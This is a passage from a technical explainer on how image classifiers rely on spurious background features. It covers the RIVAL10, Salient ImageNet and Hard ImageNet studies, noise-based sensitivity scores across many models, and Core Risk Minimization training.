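They used seven noise levels, from σ = 0.12 to σ = 0.82, and drew fresh noise ten times for each photograph at each level, for a total of about 350,000 trials per model. Singla and Feizi's usual setting, σ = 0.25, is near the lower end of this range.

The models had already seen most of the test photographs. RIVAL10 combines photographs from ImageNet's training and validation sets, then makes its own split into training and test sets. The 20 ImageNet classes it draws on have only 1,000 validation photographs in total, so at least four-fifths of the test photographs come from ImageNet's training set. Moayeri and colleagues accept this leak because they wanted to learn what the models use, not how accurate they are. It still complicates comparisons with CLIP, which did not train on ImageNet's labels. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) later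 used RIVAL10 as a baseline for harder classes and kept only the validation photographs.

### Adversarial training increases reliance on the background

On average, models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. The difference varied widely between groups of models. Moayeri and colleagues plot the group averages but don't print the numbers. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below ordinary ResNets. This was surprising because earlier researchers had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

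*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, a follow-up by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), offers an explanation. In adversarial training, the network has to withstand changes to its input up to a limit ε. Suppose the object and the water carry the same signal about the class. One linear model gives the object a weight of 1, and another gives the object and the water a weight of 0.5 each. If ε limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), an attacker can shift the first model's output by ε, but the second's by only ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that also uses the water, because the attacker has to spread the same total change over two features.

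The result differs if ε limits the change to each feature separately. The attacker can then change both features by the full ε, and the output shifts by 0.5ε + 0.5ε = ε, as before. The water then helps only if its values vary on a larger scale than the object's, so that a smaller weight is enough. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, but in real photographs they often overlap. For example, a spurious colour can be part of the object's pixels.

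Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, with five values of ε for each kind of limit. RFS fell as ε rose under both. The original study had compared only ε values of 1 and 3 and found little difference.

### Self-supervised models, image-text models and transformers

SimCLR had the second-lowest RFS, and the CLIP models scored lower than supervised models of the same design. Both methods use contrastive training, which teaches a model to match pairs, and Moayeri and colleagues conclude that it generally lowers RFS. The evidence is weaker than for adversarial training, because they tested only one SimCLR network and the CLIP models were trained on different data from the supervised models. All the CLIP models also had a new linear layer, so the result does not cover zero-shot classification.

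Among transformers, DeiT had much lower RFS than ViT. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that DeiT's heavy augmentation is the cause, but ViT was also trained on far more data, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. ViT models that cut the image into 32 × 32 pixel patches had lower RFS than those that used 16 × 16 patches.

As the noise grew, the RFS of transformers rose, while that of ResNets stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention away from a corrupted region. At low noise, transformers sometimes scored below ResNets, but accuracy is highest there and a few photographs can change RFS a great deal. The rise is therefore less certain at low noise than at high noise.

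A second experiment supports the idea that transformers handle a corrupted background better. When Moayeri and colleagues painted the background grey, the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, while transformers did well. They then trained new linear layers on photographs with grey backgrounds, but only the transformers' features still gave high accuracy. Since the new layers had learned from grey backgrounds, the grey must have damaged the ResNets' features. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding on blacked-out patches, so a ResNet's errors here do not prove that it relied on the background.

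Painting over a single attribute, such as the wheels or the ears, had little effect on any model. The largest average loss was about 3.5 points, for the CLIP ResNets, and most losses were under one point. Moayeri and colleagues infer that attributes people find informative are not very important to the classifiers. A simpler explanation is that a dog without visible ears still has many other features that distinguish it from a truck.

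### Ships, birds and saliency maps

The class of object mattered as much as the kind of model. Ships and birds had low single-image scores across five models of similar size, and background noise often did more damage than object noise. (The paper's main text names cats instead of birds, but its caption and later analysis name birds.) ViT was an exception, with high scores for every class. Moayeri and colleagues found many negative scores for DeiT.

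To find out which parts of the photographs the models were using, the researchers made saliency maps with GradCAM, a common method. They then ranked the photographs by how much more the map highlighted the background than the object. In the top-ranked photographs, the maps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds.

The maps were much less useful for comparing models. Their average IoU with the object masks was similar for all groups, despite the large differences in RFS. Adversarially trained ResNets and DeiT had low RFS, yet their maps matched the objects well. Four other measures of agreement gave no consistent ranking either. Both methods did show wide differences between classes. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that saliency maps may not fully show what a model is sensitive to, although they tried only GradCAM. The results may differ because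 a map shows where the supporting evidence lies in an intact photograph, while the noise test measures what happens when noise is added to part of it.

### Does the size of the region decide the result?

As in the drake test, equal noise on every pixel adds up to more in a larger region. If the object fills a quarter of the picture, the background has three times as many pixels, and its total noise (the square root of the summed squares) is √3, or about 1.7, times as large. A low RFS could therefore result from the object being small rather than from the model relying on the background.

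Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test at eight noise levels, with the same total noise in both regions. This reverses the bias, because the smaller region now gets stronger noise per pixel. If the object fills a quarter of a standard input (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each), a total of 100 gives noise of about σ = 0.52 per colour value in the object and 0.30 in the background. The trends among models were nearly identical in both tests. Since the tests have opposite biases and every model sees the same photographs, region size is unlikely to explain the differences between models.

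It could still explain part of the difference between classes, which became slightly smaller in the repeat. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi note that the finches in RIVAL10 are small, and suggest that small objects lead models to use the background more. *Corner Cases* (2025), which introduced the ImageNet variant *Hard-Spurious-ImageNet*, reports that the smaller the core features in ImageNet, the stronger the spurious cues in the background tend to be. Adjusting the noise cannot remove this link. A model may depend on branches because a finch fills little of the picture, because photographs of finches show distinctive branches, or both.

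### The objection to a new last layer

Singla and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on RIVAL10, object that each network's new linear layer weighs the features differently from the original one. The new layer may also discard core features that aren't needed to separate ten coarse classes. For example, a network has to use features of the ship itself to tell an ocean liner from a container ship, since both float on water. When both are labelled "ship", the water alone does much to rule out cats and trucks.

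Other research confirms that the last layer can make a large difference. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that ordinary networks learn core features well enough that their reliance on spurious ones can be corrected by retraining the last layer on photographs in which the spurious cue no longer predicts the class. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that this can improve accuracy on the worst-affected groups of images, but that the model remains susceptible to spurious cues. RIVAL10's new layers were trained on ordinary photographs, with ships on water, so their training did not discourage reliance on the background.

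The objection applies more to the scores than to the comparison between networks, because every network received a new layer in the same way. The result for adversarial training also holds without a new layer. Singla and colleagues later used the same formula on 1,000 classes with the original classifiers, and adversarial training again lowered the score of ResNets. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found further support in a test without noise or new layers. They used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in which objects appear on swapped backgrounds, and compared accuracy on backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on random ones. The random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for one adversarially trained with ε = 5.

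One result did change between the two settings. Adversarial training with a separate limit on each pixel value lowered RFS on RIVAL10, but did not consistently lower the equivalent score on 1,000 classes. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi attribute this to the classes. Ten very different classes have very different backgrounds, so it takes a large change to make one background resemble another. Their theory predicts that this kind of training favours features that require such large changes. The new layer could also be the cause, since the two tests differ in layer, classes and masks.

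Moayeri, Pope and colleagues did not claim that their results would carry over to harder tasks. They wrote that with more classes that resemble each other, models might have to rely less on the background, or might rely on it more because they need every available clue.

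## Salient ImageNet-1M: 42 models ranked by their reliance on core regions

RIVAL10 has only ten broad classes, and every network in that comparison needed a new last layer to predict them. To rank models on ImageNet's own classes, Singla and colleagues ran a noise test on 42 models using the masks from labelled neurons, which they had just extended to all 1,000 classes. They applied the RFS formula to core and non-core regions and named the result relative core sensitivity (RCS). They also changed how the test defines the two regions, because the first version could not be used to rank models.

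### Two noisy versions of the same photograph

Singla and Feizi had measured core and spurious accuracy on different photographs. On the full dataset, this would compare photographs from 357 classes with photographs from 985. The revised test uses only photographs that have at least one core mask and makes two noisy versions of each, so both accuracies come from the same photographs.

Another change deals with masks that are too small. If a mask covers only a bird's head, noise meant for the surroundings also falls on the bird's body. Singla and colleagues merge a photograph's core masks as before and then enlarge the merged mask in 15 rounds. In each round, every pixel takes the highest value in the 5 × 5 square around it. This moves the mask's edge outwards by two pixels per round, or 30 in total, in a picture 224 pixels wide.

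Everything outside the enlarged mask then counts as non-core. If c̃ is the enlarged mask, the revised measures are:

- Core accuracy is the share of photographs that a model classifies correctly when the input is x + σ(z ⊙ (1 − c̃)), with the noise outside the core.
- Spurious accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the input is x + σ(z ⊙ c̃), with the noise on the core.

Both are averages over classes. The masks are soft, so a pixel with a core value of 0.7 receives 70% of the noise in one version and 30% in the other.

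The revised test no longer uses the spurious masks, which were less reliable than the core masks. But "spurious accuracy" now covers more than known spurious features, because the non-core region also contains cues the labelling missed and any part of the object outside the enlarged mask. A model that recognises a drake by its tail may therefore appear to rely on the surroundings. Enlarging the mask can also cause the opposite error, since a 30-pixel margin around the drake's head includes some of the water.

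The test set contains the 65 photographs that most strongly activate each labelled neuron in each class, for a total of 226,946. The remaining 1,054,221 photographs are for training. The two sets together make up ImageNet's training set, so the networks trained on ImageNet had again already seen the test photographs. The zero-shot CLIP models did not have this advantage, since they had not learned from ImageNet's labels.

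Workers marked all five neurons as spurious for 15 classes. The test leaves these classes out because they have no core mask, even though the network that supplied the features depended most clearly on the surroundings in these classes.

### Convolutional networks score higher than transformers

The 42 models are 22 convolutional networks and 20 transformers. They include four adversarially trained ResNets, seven self-supervised models and four CLIP models. The supervised transformers include ViT, DeiT and two designs closer to convolutional networks, ConViT and Swin. ConViT builds in some of the assumptions of convolution, and Swin applies attention within small windows of the image.

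Singla and colleagues used nearly all the models as released. The self-supervised models needed an added linear layer, and the CLIP models classified images zero-shot, using the average of eight captions per class.

All the tests used noise of σ = 0.25. ResNet-50 classifies 84.47% of photographs correctly with noise outside the core and 57.59% with noise on the core. The gap is 26.88 points and the average is 71.03%. The largest possible gap at that average is 2 × (100 − 71.03) = 57.94 points, so RCS is 26.88/57.94, or 0.464. The same calculation gives much lower scores for two transformers. In their names, B stands for the "base" size, and the last number is the patch width in pixels.

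| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 92.22% | 95.76% | 73.08% |
| Core accuracy | 84.47% | 94.62% | 65.41% |
| Spurious accuracy | 57.59% | 91.61% | 55.83% |
| Gap (points) | 26.88 | 3.01 | 9.58 |
| Largest possible gap (points) | 57.94 | 13.77 | 78.76 |
| RCS | 0.464 | 0.219 | 0.122 |

These three models fit the pattern Singla and colleagues report, in which convolutional networks have a higher average RCS (0.41) than transformers (0.23). The two CLIP transformers have the lowest scores of all, 0.14 and 0.12. The CLIP ResNets average 0.25, which is also low for convolutional networks.

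Self-supervised training lowered RCS by 0.15 in ResNets and raised it by 0.10 in transformers, so self-supervised models of both designs had similar scores. Larger patches lowered RCS, as they had lowered RFS on RIVAL10. The average for ViT fell from 0.29 with 16-pixel patches to 0.19 with 32-pixel patches. Model size had only small and inconsistent effects.

Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, but the whole decrease comes from the two networks trained with the larger limit, ε = 3, which each score 0.31. With ε = 1, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 score slightly higher than the ordinary versions.

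### The ranking with a different ceiling

RCS is scaled as if any model could reach 100% core accuracy. But CLIP ViT-B/32 classifies only 73.08% of clean photographs correctly, and adding noise outside the core should not normally raise that accuracy. If such noise did not lower its accuracy at all, and its average accuracy under noise stayed at 60.62%, its spurious accuracy would be 48.16% and its RCS only 0.32, still well below ResNet-50's actual score. Similarly, DeiT-B/16 is very accurate but could not score above 0.38, because it loses so little accuracy to noise anywhere that even its largest realistic gap between core and spurious accuracy is small compared with the gap the formula allows.

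The alternative is to use each model's accuracy without noise as the ceiling. Let d_core be the accuracy lost to noise on the core and d_out the accuracy lost to noise outside it. Then

drop ratio = (d_core − d_out) / (d_core + d_out)

The ratio is 0 if noise lowers accuracy by the same amount in either region and 1 if only noise in the core region lowers it. Its denominator is the largest gap possible at a given average, assuming core accuracy cannot exceed accuracy without noise. Singla and colleagues do not report this ratio, which is newly calculated here from the accuracies they published for all 42 models.

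ResNet-50 loses 34.63 points to noise on the core and 7.75 to noise outside it, so its drop ratio is 26.88/42.38, or 0.63. DeiT-B/16 gets 0.57, so most of the difference between these two models disappears. CLIP ViT-B/32 gets 0.38. Swin-S, the small version of Swin, has an RCS of only 0.22 but a drop ratio of 0.81, because it loses 4.36 points to noise on the core and 0.46 to noise outside it.

| Group | Models | Average RCS | Average drop ratio |
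|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised convolutional | 13 | 0.46 | 0.74 (nine models) |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 4 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Self-supervised ResNet | 3 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| CLIP ResNet | 2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Supervised transformer | 14 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Self-supervised transformer | 4 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| CLIP transformer | 2 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Supervised convolutional networks still have the highest average drop ratio, but it is only about a third higher than that of supervised transformers, while their average RCS is twice as high. The lead in drop ratio also depends on which networks are in the group. Small, efficient designs such as MobileNetV2 (0.89) raise the average, while ResNet-50 and the older VGG networks score between 0.62 and 0.64, not far above most of the DeiT and ConViT models.

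CLIP remains low under both measures. Only ViT-T/16, the smallest transformer in the test, has a lower drop ratio than CLIP ViT-B/32, at 0.34. ViT-T/16's accuracy falls to 11.73% with noise on the core and cannot fall much further. Taking that limit into account would raise its drop ratio to 0.52 and leave the other models' ratios unchanged.

Self-supervised transformers lose their advantage, averaging 0.55 against 0.56 for supervised ones. The self-supervised ones have a higher RCS mainly because they lose more accuracy to noise in general, which leaves room for a wider gap. In ResNets, self-supervised training still appears to lower the score, but by different amounts for different methods. DINO's ResNet-50 gets 0.62, almost the same as the supervised one, while SimCLR's gets 0.47.

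Measured by drop ratio, the effect of adversarial training is mixed. For ResNet-18, the ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.62 with ε = 1 and 0.61 with ε = 3. For ResNet-50, it rises from 0.63 to 0.67 with either value of ε. The 1,000-class test therefore supports RIVAL10's result on adversarial training less strongly than the average RCS suggests. The ImageNet-9 experiment with swapped backgrounds is unaffected, since it uses neither formula. The effect of patch size remains, as moving from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowers the drop ratio from 0.53 to 0.41 for the small ViT and from 0.54 to 0.44 for the base one.

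The drop ratio becomes unstable when a model loses very little accuracy. If Swin-S had lost one more point of accuracy to noise outside the core region, its score would have been 0.50 instead of 0.81. The scores of individual Swin, DeiT and ConViT models are therefore less certain than those of models that lose 20 or 30 points.

### Four networks that do better with noise

The average for supervised convolutional networks covers only nine of the 13 because the drop ratio isn't meaningful for the other four. Those four are more accurate with noise outside the core regions than with no noise, so their ratios exceed 1. EfficientNet-B4's accuracy rises from 87.18% to 91.16%, and that of ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet, rises from 88.07% to 91.19%. ResNet-34 and Wide ResNet-50 gain less than half a percentage point each.

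Noise outside the core region can raise accuracy if it hides something misleading, such as other objects that compete with the labelled one. The clean background would then have been causing errors, so high core accuracy would not mean that the network ignores backgrounds.

Alternatively, something in the test may have lowered these networks' accuracy on the clean photographs. Larger versions of the same design normally do better, but EfficientNet-B4 does worse on these photographs than the smaller EfficientNet-B0 (89.52%), and ResNet-34 does worse than the smaller ResNet-18. The published accuracies are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

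The gains also affect the example that Singla and colleagues use to argue that standard accuracy is not enough to judge a model. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, another convolutional network, differ by only 0.37 points in accuracy without noise but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. About four of the 9.23 points come from EfficientNet-B4's unexplained gain.

A clearer comparison in the same table is between MobileNetV2 and a small transformer trained with MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo. They classify 83.82% and 84.38% of clean photographs correctly. With noise outside the core region, MobileNetV2's accuracy falls only to 81.15%, while the MoCo-v3 model's falls to 73.67%. With noise on the core region, MobileNetV2 does worse, at 36.88% against 46.63%. A general difference in noise tolerance cannot explain these results, because each model does better than the other in one condition.

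### Transformers can lose less accuracy and still score lower

Singla and colleagues also give 43 examples of individual spurious features. For each, they take 65 photographs, add noise only to the regions where that feature responds, and report how much accuracy up to four models lose. ViT-B/32 loses less than ResNet-50 in every example except one, which is a feature of the class horse cart. When the noise covers the wires in front of cougars, for instance, ResNet-50 loses 43.1 points and ViT-B/32 loses 6.2.

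This seems to contradict the ranking, in which ViT-B/32 has an RCS of 0.18 and ResNet-50 has 0.46. But ViT-B/32 loses less accuracy wherever the noise is. In the main test, noise outside the core lowers its accuracy by 5.07 points, compared with 7.75 for ResNet-50, and noise on the core lowers it by 12.95 points, compared with 34.63. Its loss from non-core noise is smaller than ResNet-50's but makes up a larger share of its total loss. RCS and the drop ratio both measure how a model's sensitivity is divided between the regions. Someone who wants a classifier whose accuracy drops little under background noise may care more about the absolute loss, which is smaller for ViT-B/32.

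The examples may make the transformer look better than it is, if Singla and colleagues chose features that ResNet-50 relies on heavily. They are more useful for comparing ViT-B/32 with CLIP ViT-B/32, which have the same design and patch size but were trained differently. The captions clearly identify both models in 40 of the examples, and CLIP loses more accuracy than ViT-B/32 in 36 of these. It loses 72.3 points when noise is added to the cougars' wires, and its accuracy falls from 67.7% to zero when noise is added to one background feature of the three-toed sloth. CLIP's low ranking is therefore not due only to how RCS treats models with low accuracy.

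Another reason for caution about transformers is that the models were tested at only one noise level. On RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues had found that transformers' scores rose as the noise increased. At σ = 0.25, DeiT-B/16 loses only about four points even when the noise is on the core region. Stronger noise might narrow the difference between the two designs or reverse it.

Earlier tests with swapped backgrounds also gave mixed results. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports that ViT did better on ImageNet-9 than BiT, a convolutional network, but worse than ResNet-50.

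### Possible reasons for the low scores

Singla and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low scores of transformers and CLIP, but present them as conjectures that need detailed experiments.

One possible explanation is that transformers lack a suitable inductive bias, the assumptions built into a network's design. A convolutional network's filters direct it towards local patterns, whereas a transformer has to learn how to combine patches from its training data. If this were the main cause, ConViT and Swin should do better than other transformers, since their designs restore some of the missing structure. But their RCS scores, between 0.17 and 0.23, are about the same as DeiT's. Two of the three Swin models do much better by drop ratio, though their scores are among the least stable.

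Another conjecture is that heavy augmentation, which ConViT and Swin share with DeiT, might teach a network to use the surroundings when the object is hard to see, because some of the alterations can damage the object itself. ViT, trained without DeiT's procedure, is a rough comparison. The RCS scores fit the conjecture (0.27 for ViT-B/16 and 0.22 for DeiT-B/16), but the drop ratios (0.54 and 0.57) do not. Self-supervised methods also use augmentation, so the conjecture would not easily explain why self-supervised transformers have higher RCS either.

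Singla and colleagues suggest that the text used in zero-shot CLIP may introduce further spurious cues. The text cannot fully explain CLIP's low scores, because CLIP models also scored low on RIVAL10, where a new linear layer had replaced the text. CLIP's training data or its contrastive training could be responsible. In the 1,000-class test, it may also matter that the other models had trained on the test photographs and CLIP had not.

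### Core Risk Minimization

With more than a million photographs, the dataset is also large enough to train networks. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, looks for weights that keep the average error low on the photographs as they are. Singla and colleagues propose Core Risk Minimization, which looks for weights θ that keep it low when there is noise outside the core:

min over θ of the average of L(x + z ⊙ (1 − c), y)

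Here L is the loss, z is random noise with standard deviation σ, c is the core mask and y is the label. If a photograph has no known core region, as with the matchstick hidden by its flame, c is set to 1 everywhere, so no noise is added and the photograph is used as in ordinary training. Singla and colleagues add noise to the whole non-core region, rather than only to known spurious features, because the dataset has far more core masks than spurious ones.

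They tried two methods. The first adds fresh noise to the non-core region during training. Networks overfitted to this noise and became less accurate on clean photographs, so Singla and colleagues left it out of randomly chosen batches, for example half of them. The second method, saliency regularization, uses no noise. It calculates how much a small change to each pixel would change the loss, and adds a penalty to the training objective for sensitivity outside the core:

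L_sal = ‖(1 − c) ⊙ ∇ₓL‖²

The gradient, ∇ₓL, lists these sensitivities for every pixel value. The two methods are easy to combine because one changes the input and the other changes the objective.

The training masks are rougher than the test masks. To use as many photographs as possible, Singla and colleagues included the maps of all of a class's core neurons, even in photographs that activate them only weakly. They also did not enlarge the masks. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 15 passes through the data, without the usual random cropping, because the masks fit only one fixed crop of each photograph. The table gives averages over four runs and the reported spread between them.

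| Training | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 |
| Saliency regularization | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 |

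Using both methods raised core accuracy by 11.84 points. This improvement does not depend on the RCS formula, since the drop ratio also rose, from 0.47 to 0.71. Accuracy on clean photographs rose by 0.58 points, which may be due to chance because it is smaller than the spread between the ordinary runs. Unlike the networks in the 42-model comparison, these networks had not trained on the test photographs.

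It is less clear what the networks learned. Training and testing used the same kind of noise, so a network could have learned to ignore the noisy part of a picture. That would raise core accuracy and lower spurious accuracy, as in the table, without making the network rely less on a clean background. The networks did not simply become more tolerant of noise everywhere, because that would have raised spurious accuracy too. Saliency regularization alone, which adds no noise in training, raised core accuracy by only 2.35 points.

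*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that random noise is enough. In the linear model it analyzes, D irrelevant inputs match the correct answer exactly, and one relevant input matches it with an error of variance 1/K. After training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs, the relevant input gets K/(K + D) of the total weight. If K is 10, that is half the weight when there are 10 irrelevant inputs, but only 1% when there are 990. The noise in each irrelevant input is independent, so it largely averages out across many of them. The background of a photograph has thousands of pixels, so a network can still extract information from it despite random noise.

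Heo and colleagues instead search for the most damaging change to the irrelevant region, as in adversarial training, and combine this with saliency regularization. They tested the combination on six Salient ImageNet classes with about 600 photographs, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. RCS rose from 0.48 to 0.65, while accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6%. They report no result for random noise on these photographs.

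One reported test used photographs of skin lesions, where a coloured patch appears in half of the non-cancerous cases and networks learn to use it. The test photographs had no added noise, so the objection about training and testing with the same noise doesn't apply. Accuracy on the worst-affected group was 55.9% with ordinary training, 55.2% with random noise on the patch and 67.5% with the combined method.

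*ForAug* (2025) describes a way to train on ImageNet by placing objects on backgrounds from other photographs instead of adding noise. The method still needs some unaltered photographs, and mixing them back in improved performance by two to three percentage points. Core Risk Minimization similarly needed batches without noise.

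## Hard ImageNet: fifteen classes whose strongest features are all spurious

The comparison of 42 models left out 15 classes that had no core masks because workers had marked all five neurons for each class as spurious. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi considered these arguably the most interesting classes in ImageNet. They paid people to outline the objects by hand and released the result as Hard ImageNet.

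Nine of the classes come from sport and recreation: balance beam, horizontal bar (in gymnastics), volleyball, hockey puck, baseball player, ski, dog sled, snorkel and swimming cap. The other six are howler monkey, patio, seat belt, miniskirt, sunglasses and the space bar of a keyboard. Chance alone would not produce fifteen such classes. In Salient ImageNet, 12.6% of the 5,000 feature labels are spurious. If those were spread at random, the probability that all five of a class's labels were spurious would be about 3 in 100,000 (0.126⁵), and probably none of the 1,000 classes would meet that condition.

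The five neurons for dog sled respond to dogs, trees and snow, but not to the sled. The five for patio respond to windows, a house and furniture, which are less clearly spurious because it is hard to say what a patio looks like without them. The choice of the fifteen classes also depends on what one adversarially trained ResNet-50 learned. Moayeri and colleagues do not claim that these classes have the strongest spurious cues in ImageNet.

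### Outlines for 19,847 photographs

Hard ImageNet takes its 19,097 training photographs from ImageNet's training set and its 750 validation photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Models trained on ImageNet were therefore not trained on the 750 validation photographs, whereas their training included most or all of the photographs used in the earlier tests on RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet.

Workers on Mechanical Turk first took an exam in which they outlined one object from each class, and needed an IoU of at least 0.65 to pass. Moayeri and colleagues then sent them tips on common mistakes. In the main task, photographs with known outlines made up 10% of the validation work and 5% of the training work, and workers averaged an IoU of 0.76 on them. If a worker did very badly, other workers redid that worker's outlines. Five people outlined each validation photograph, and a pixel counts as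 part of the object if at least three of them included it. Each training photograph has only one outline, which is less reliable.

The workers earned 20 cents per outline, so the full set cost roughly $4,600 before bonuses. That is nearly twice the cost of labelling the neurons for all 1,000 classes, which explains why hand-drawn masks cover so few classes.

### Classifying photographs without the object

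If a model recognises snorkels by their own features, it should stop answering "snorkel" once the snorkel is gone. Moayeri and colleagues removed the object in three ways:

- They painted the object's pixels grey, which leaves its outline visible.
- They painted the whole rectangle around the object grey, which hides the outline.
- They covered the rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the same photograph, repeated if it was too small.

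If a photograph showed several sunglasses, they covered each pair separately to preserve as much background as possible.

The researchers tested two versions each of a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-Small, a transformer of about the same size. The unmodified version chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the refitted version has a new last layer that chooses among the 15. For comparison, they ran the same tests on RIVAL10's validation photographs, using its 20 original ImageNet classes for the unmodified models.

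The unmodified DeiT still predicted the missing object's class more than half the time under each of the three kinds of removal, several times as often as on RIVAL10. Four other unmodified networks showed the same contrast between the two datasets. The table gives their accuracy on whole photographs and with a neighbouring tile covering the object, and their relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), the noise-based score from RIVAL10.

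| Network | Hard ImageNet, whole | Hard ImageNet, tile | RIVAL10, whole | RIVAL10, tile | RFS, Hard ImageNet | RFS, RIVAL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 80.59% | 59.30% | 86.96% | 18.50% | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| ConViT | 79.92% | 55.93% | 85.74% | 16.68% | −0.12 | 0.31 |
| DenseNet-161 | 57.68% | 29.65% | 78.67% | 2.73% | −0.26 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 | 71.83% | 42.86% | 76.74% | 3.44% | −0.53 | 0.80 |

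Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so even VGG-16's 3.44% on RIVAL10 is above chance. On Hard ImageNet, the networks kept between half and three-quarters of their accuracy without the object.

The refitted models did better still. DeiT scored 96.79% on whole photographs, 84.22% with the object in grey, 80.48% with the rectangle in grey and 81.15% with the tile. ResNet-50 scored 94.25%, 75.94%, 69.39% and 67.38% on the same four tests. Guessing among 15 classes would be right 6.7% of the time. The task is easier than the 1,000-way one, because the model has to distinguish a ski slope from a swimming pool or an ice rink, but not from every other snowy scene in ImageNet. But the refitted models did worse without the object on RIVAL10, which has only ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

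### Noise and heatmaps

On Hard ImageNet, RFS was often negative, meaning that background noise lowered accuracy more than object noise did. With noise of σ = 0.25, the refitted DeiT scored −0.19 and the refitted ResNet-50 −0.18. At σ = 0.5, they scored −0.35 and −0.27. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models are not really learning to detect these objects.

The size of the background probably explains part of the difference from RIVAL10. These scores come from adding equal noise to every pixel, so a larger background receives more noise in total. Moayeri and colleagues also ran the test with equal total noise in both regions. In that test, the refitted models scored about the same on both datasets at low noise levels, but their RFS was still lower on Hard ImageNet at higher levels. The unmodified models had a lower RFS on Hard ImageNet at every level.

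The choice of classes can also reverse a ranking of models. Of the four networks in the table, VGG-16 has the highest RFS on RIVAL10 and the lowest on Hard ImageNet. Both transformers, Swin and ConViT, score higher than both convolutional networks on Hard ImageNet, whereas convolutional networks had the higher average on the 1,000-class test. Four networks are too few to establish a rule about design, but a model that relies on the object to recognize ships and trucks may still rely on the surroundings to recognize skis.

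The third measure uses heatmaps from GradCAM, the saliency method also used in the RIVAL10 study. Moayeri and colleagues kept the pixels with at least half the maximum value and calculated their IoU with the object's outline. The refitted DeiT averaged 20.9% and the refitted ResNet-50 18.4%, well below their scores on RIVAL10. In the worst cases, the heatmaps highlighted the gymnast instead of the bar, the dogs instead of the sled, and the other keys instead of the space bar.

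The average IoUs are hard to interpret because small objects lower the score even when the heatmap highlights the right place. If the highlighted area covers 20% of the picture and contains an entire snorkel that covers 5%, the IoU is only 25%. Swin's average was below 7% on both datasets despite its high accuracy, which suggests that GradCAM's maps don't represent that network well. The heatmaps are more useful for finding individual cues, such as the keys, than for measuring how much a model relies on them.

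### Small objects near the edge

Hard ImageNet objects take up much less of the picture than RIVAL10 objects and are less often in the middle. Some, such as pucks and swimming caps, are small. Skis and space bars are long and thin, so any square picture of one includes a lot of background. Snorkels and balance beams usually appear with a person, who is much larger. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that size and position probably lead models to rely on the surroundings.

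The standard preparation of test photographs, which shrinks each one and keeps only a central square, makes this worse. Cropping removes at most a quarter of the object on RIVAL10, but often much more on Hard ImageNet, and sometimes the entire object. The model then has to use the surroundings to answer correctly, so some of DeiT's 96.79% score on "whole" photographs comes from pictures with little or none of the object left.

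Small object size does not explain all fifteen classes. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central, and patios fill much of the picture. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that dense foliage, the grass and dirt of a baseball field, and patio furniture are very easy for a network to recognise.

In *Corner Cases*, Mishal Fatima, Steffen Jung and Margret Keuper measured the size and position of objects across all of ImageNet. For each class, they calculated how much of the picture the rectangle around the object covers on average, and how close its centre is to the centre of the picture. The average object rectangle covers about half the picture. Of all 1,000 classes, balance beam has the smallest objects and volleyball the least central ones, and both are in Hard ImageNet.

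Fatima and colleagues then erased the objects with inpainting software, which fills a gap with plausible background, and had a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Base, classify what was left. The network tended to keep more of its accuracy on classes with small, off-centre objects. The correlation was weak, as they expected, because classes also differ in how hard their objects are to recognise.

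### Moving the object to another background

A correlation between classes can't separate the effect of an object's size from that of its usual setting, so Fatima and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, to control both. They cut out the rectangle around each object, resized it to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide, and pasted it onto an inpainted background 224 pixels wide. The smallest square covers a sixteenth of the picture and the largest a quarter. They placed each square in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or one from a randomly chosen class, which gave 12 combinations of size, position and background.

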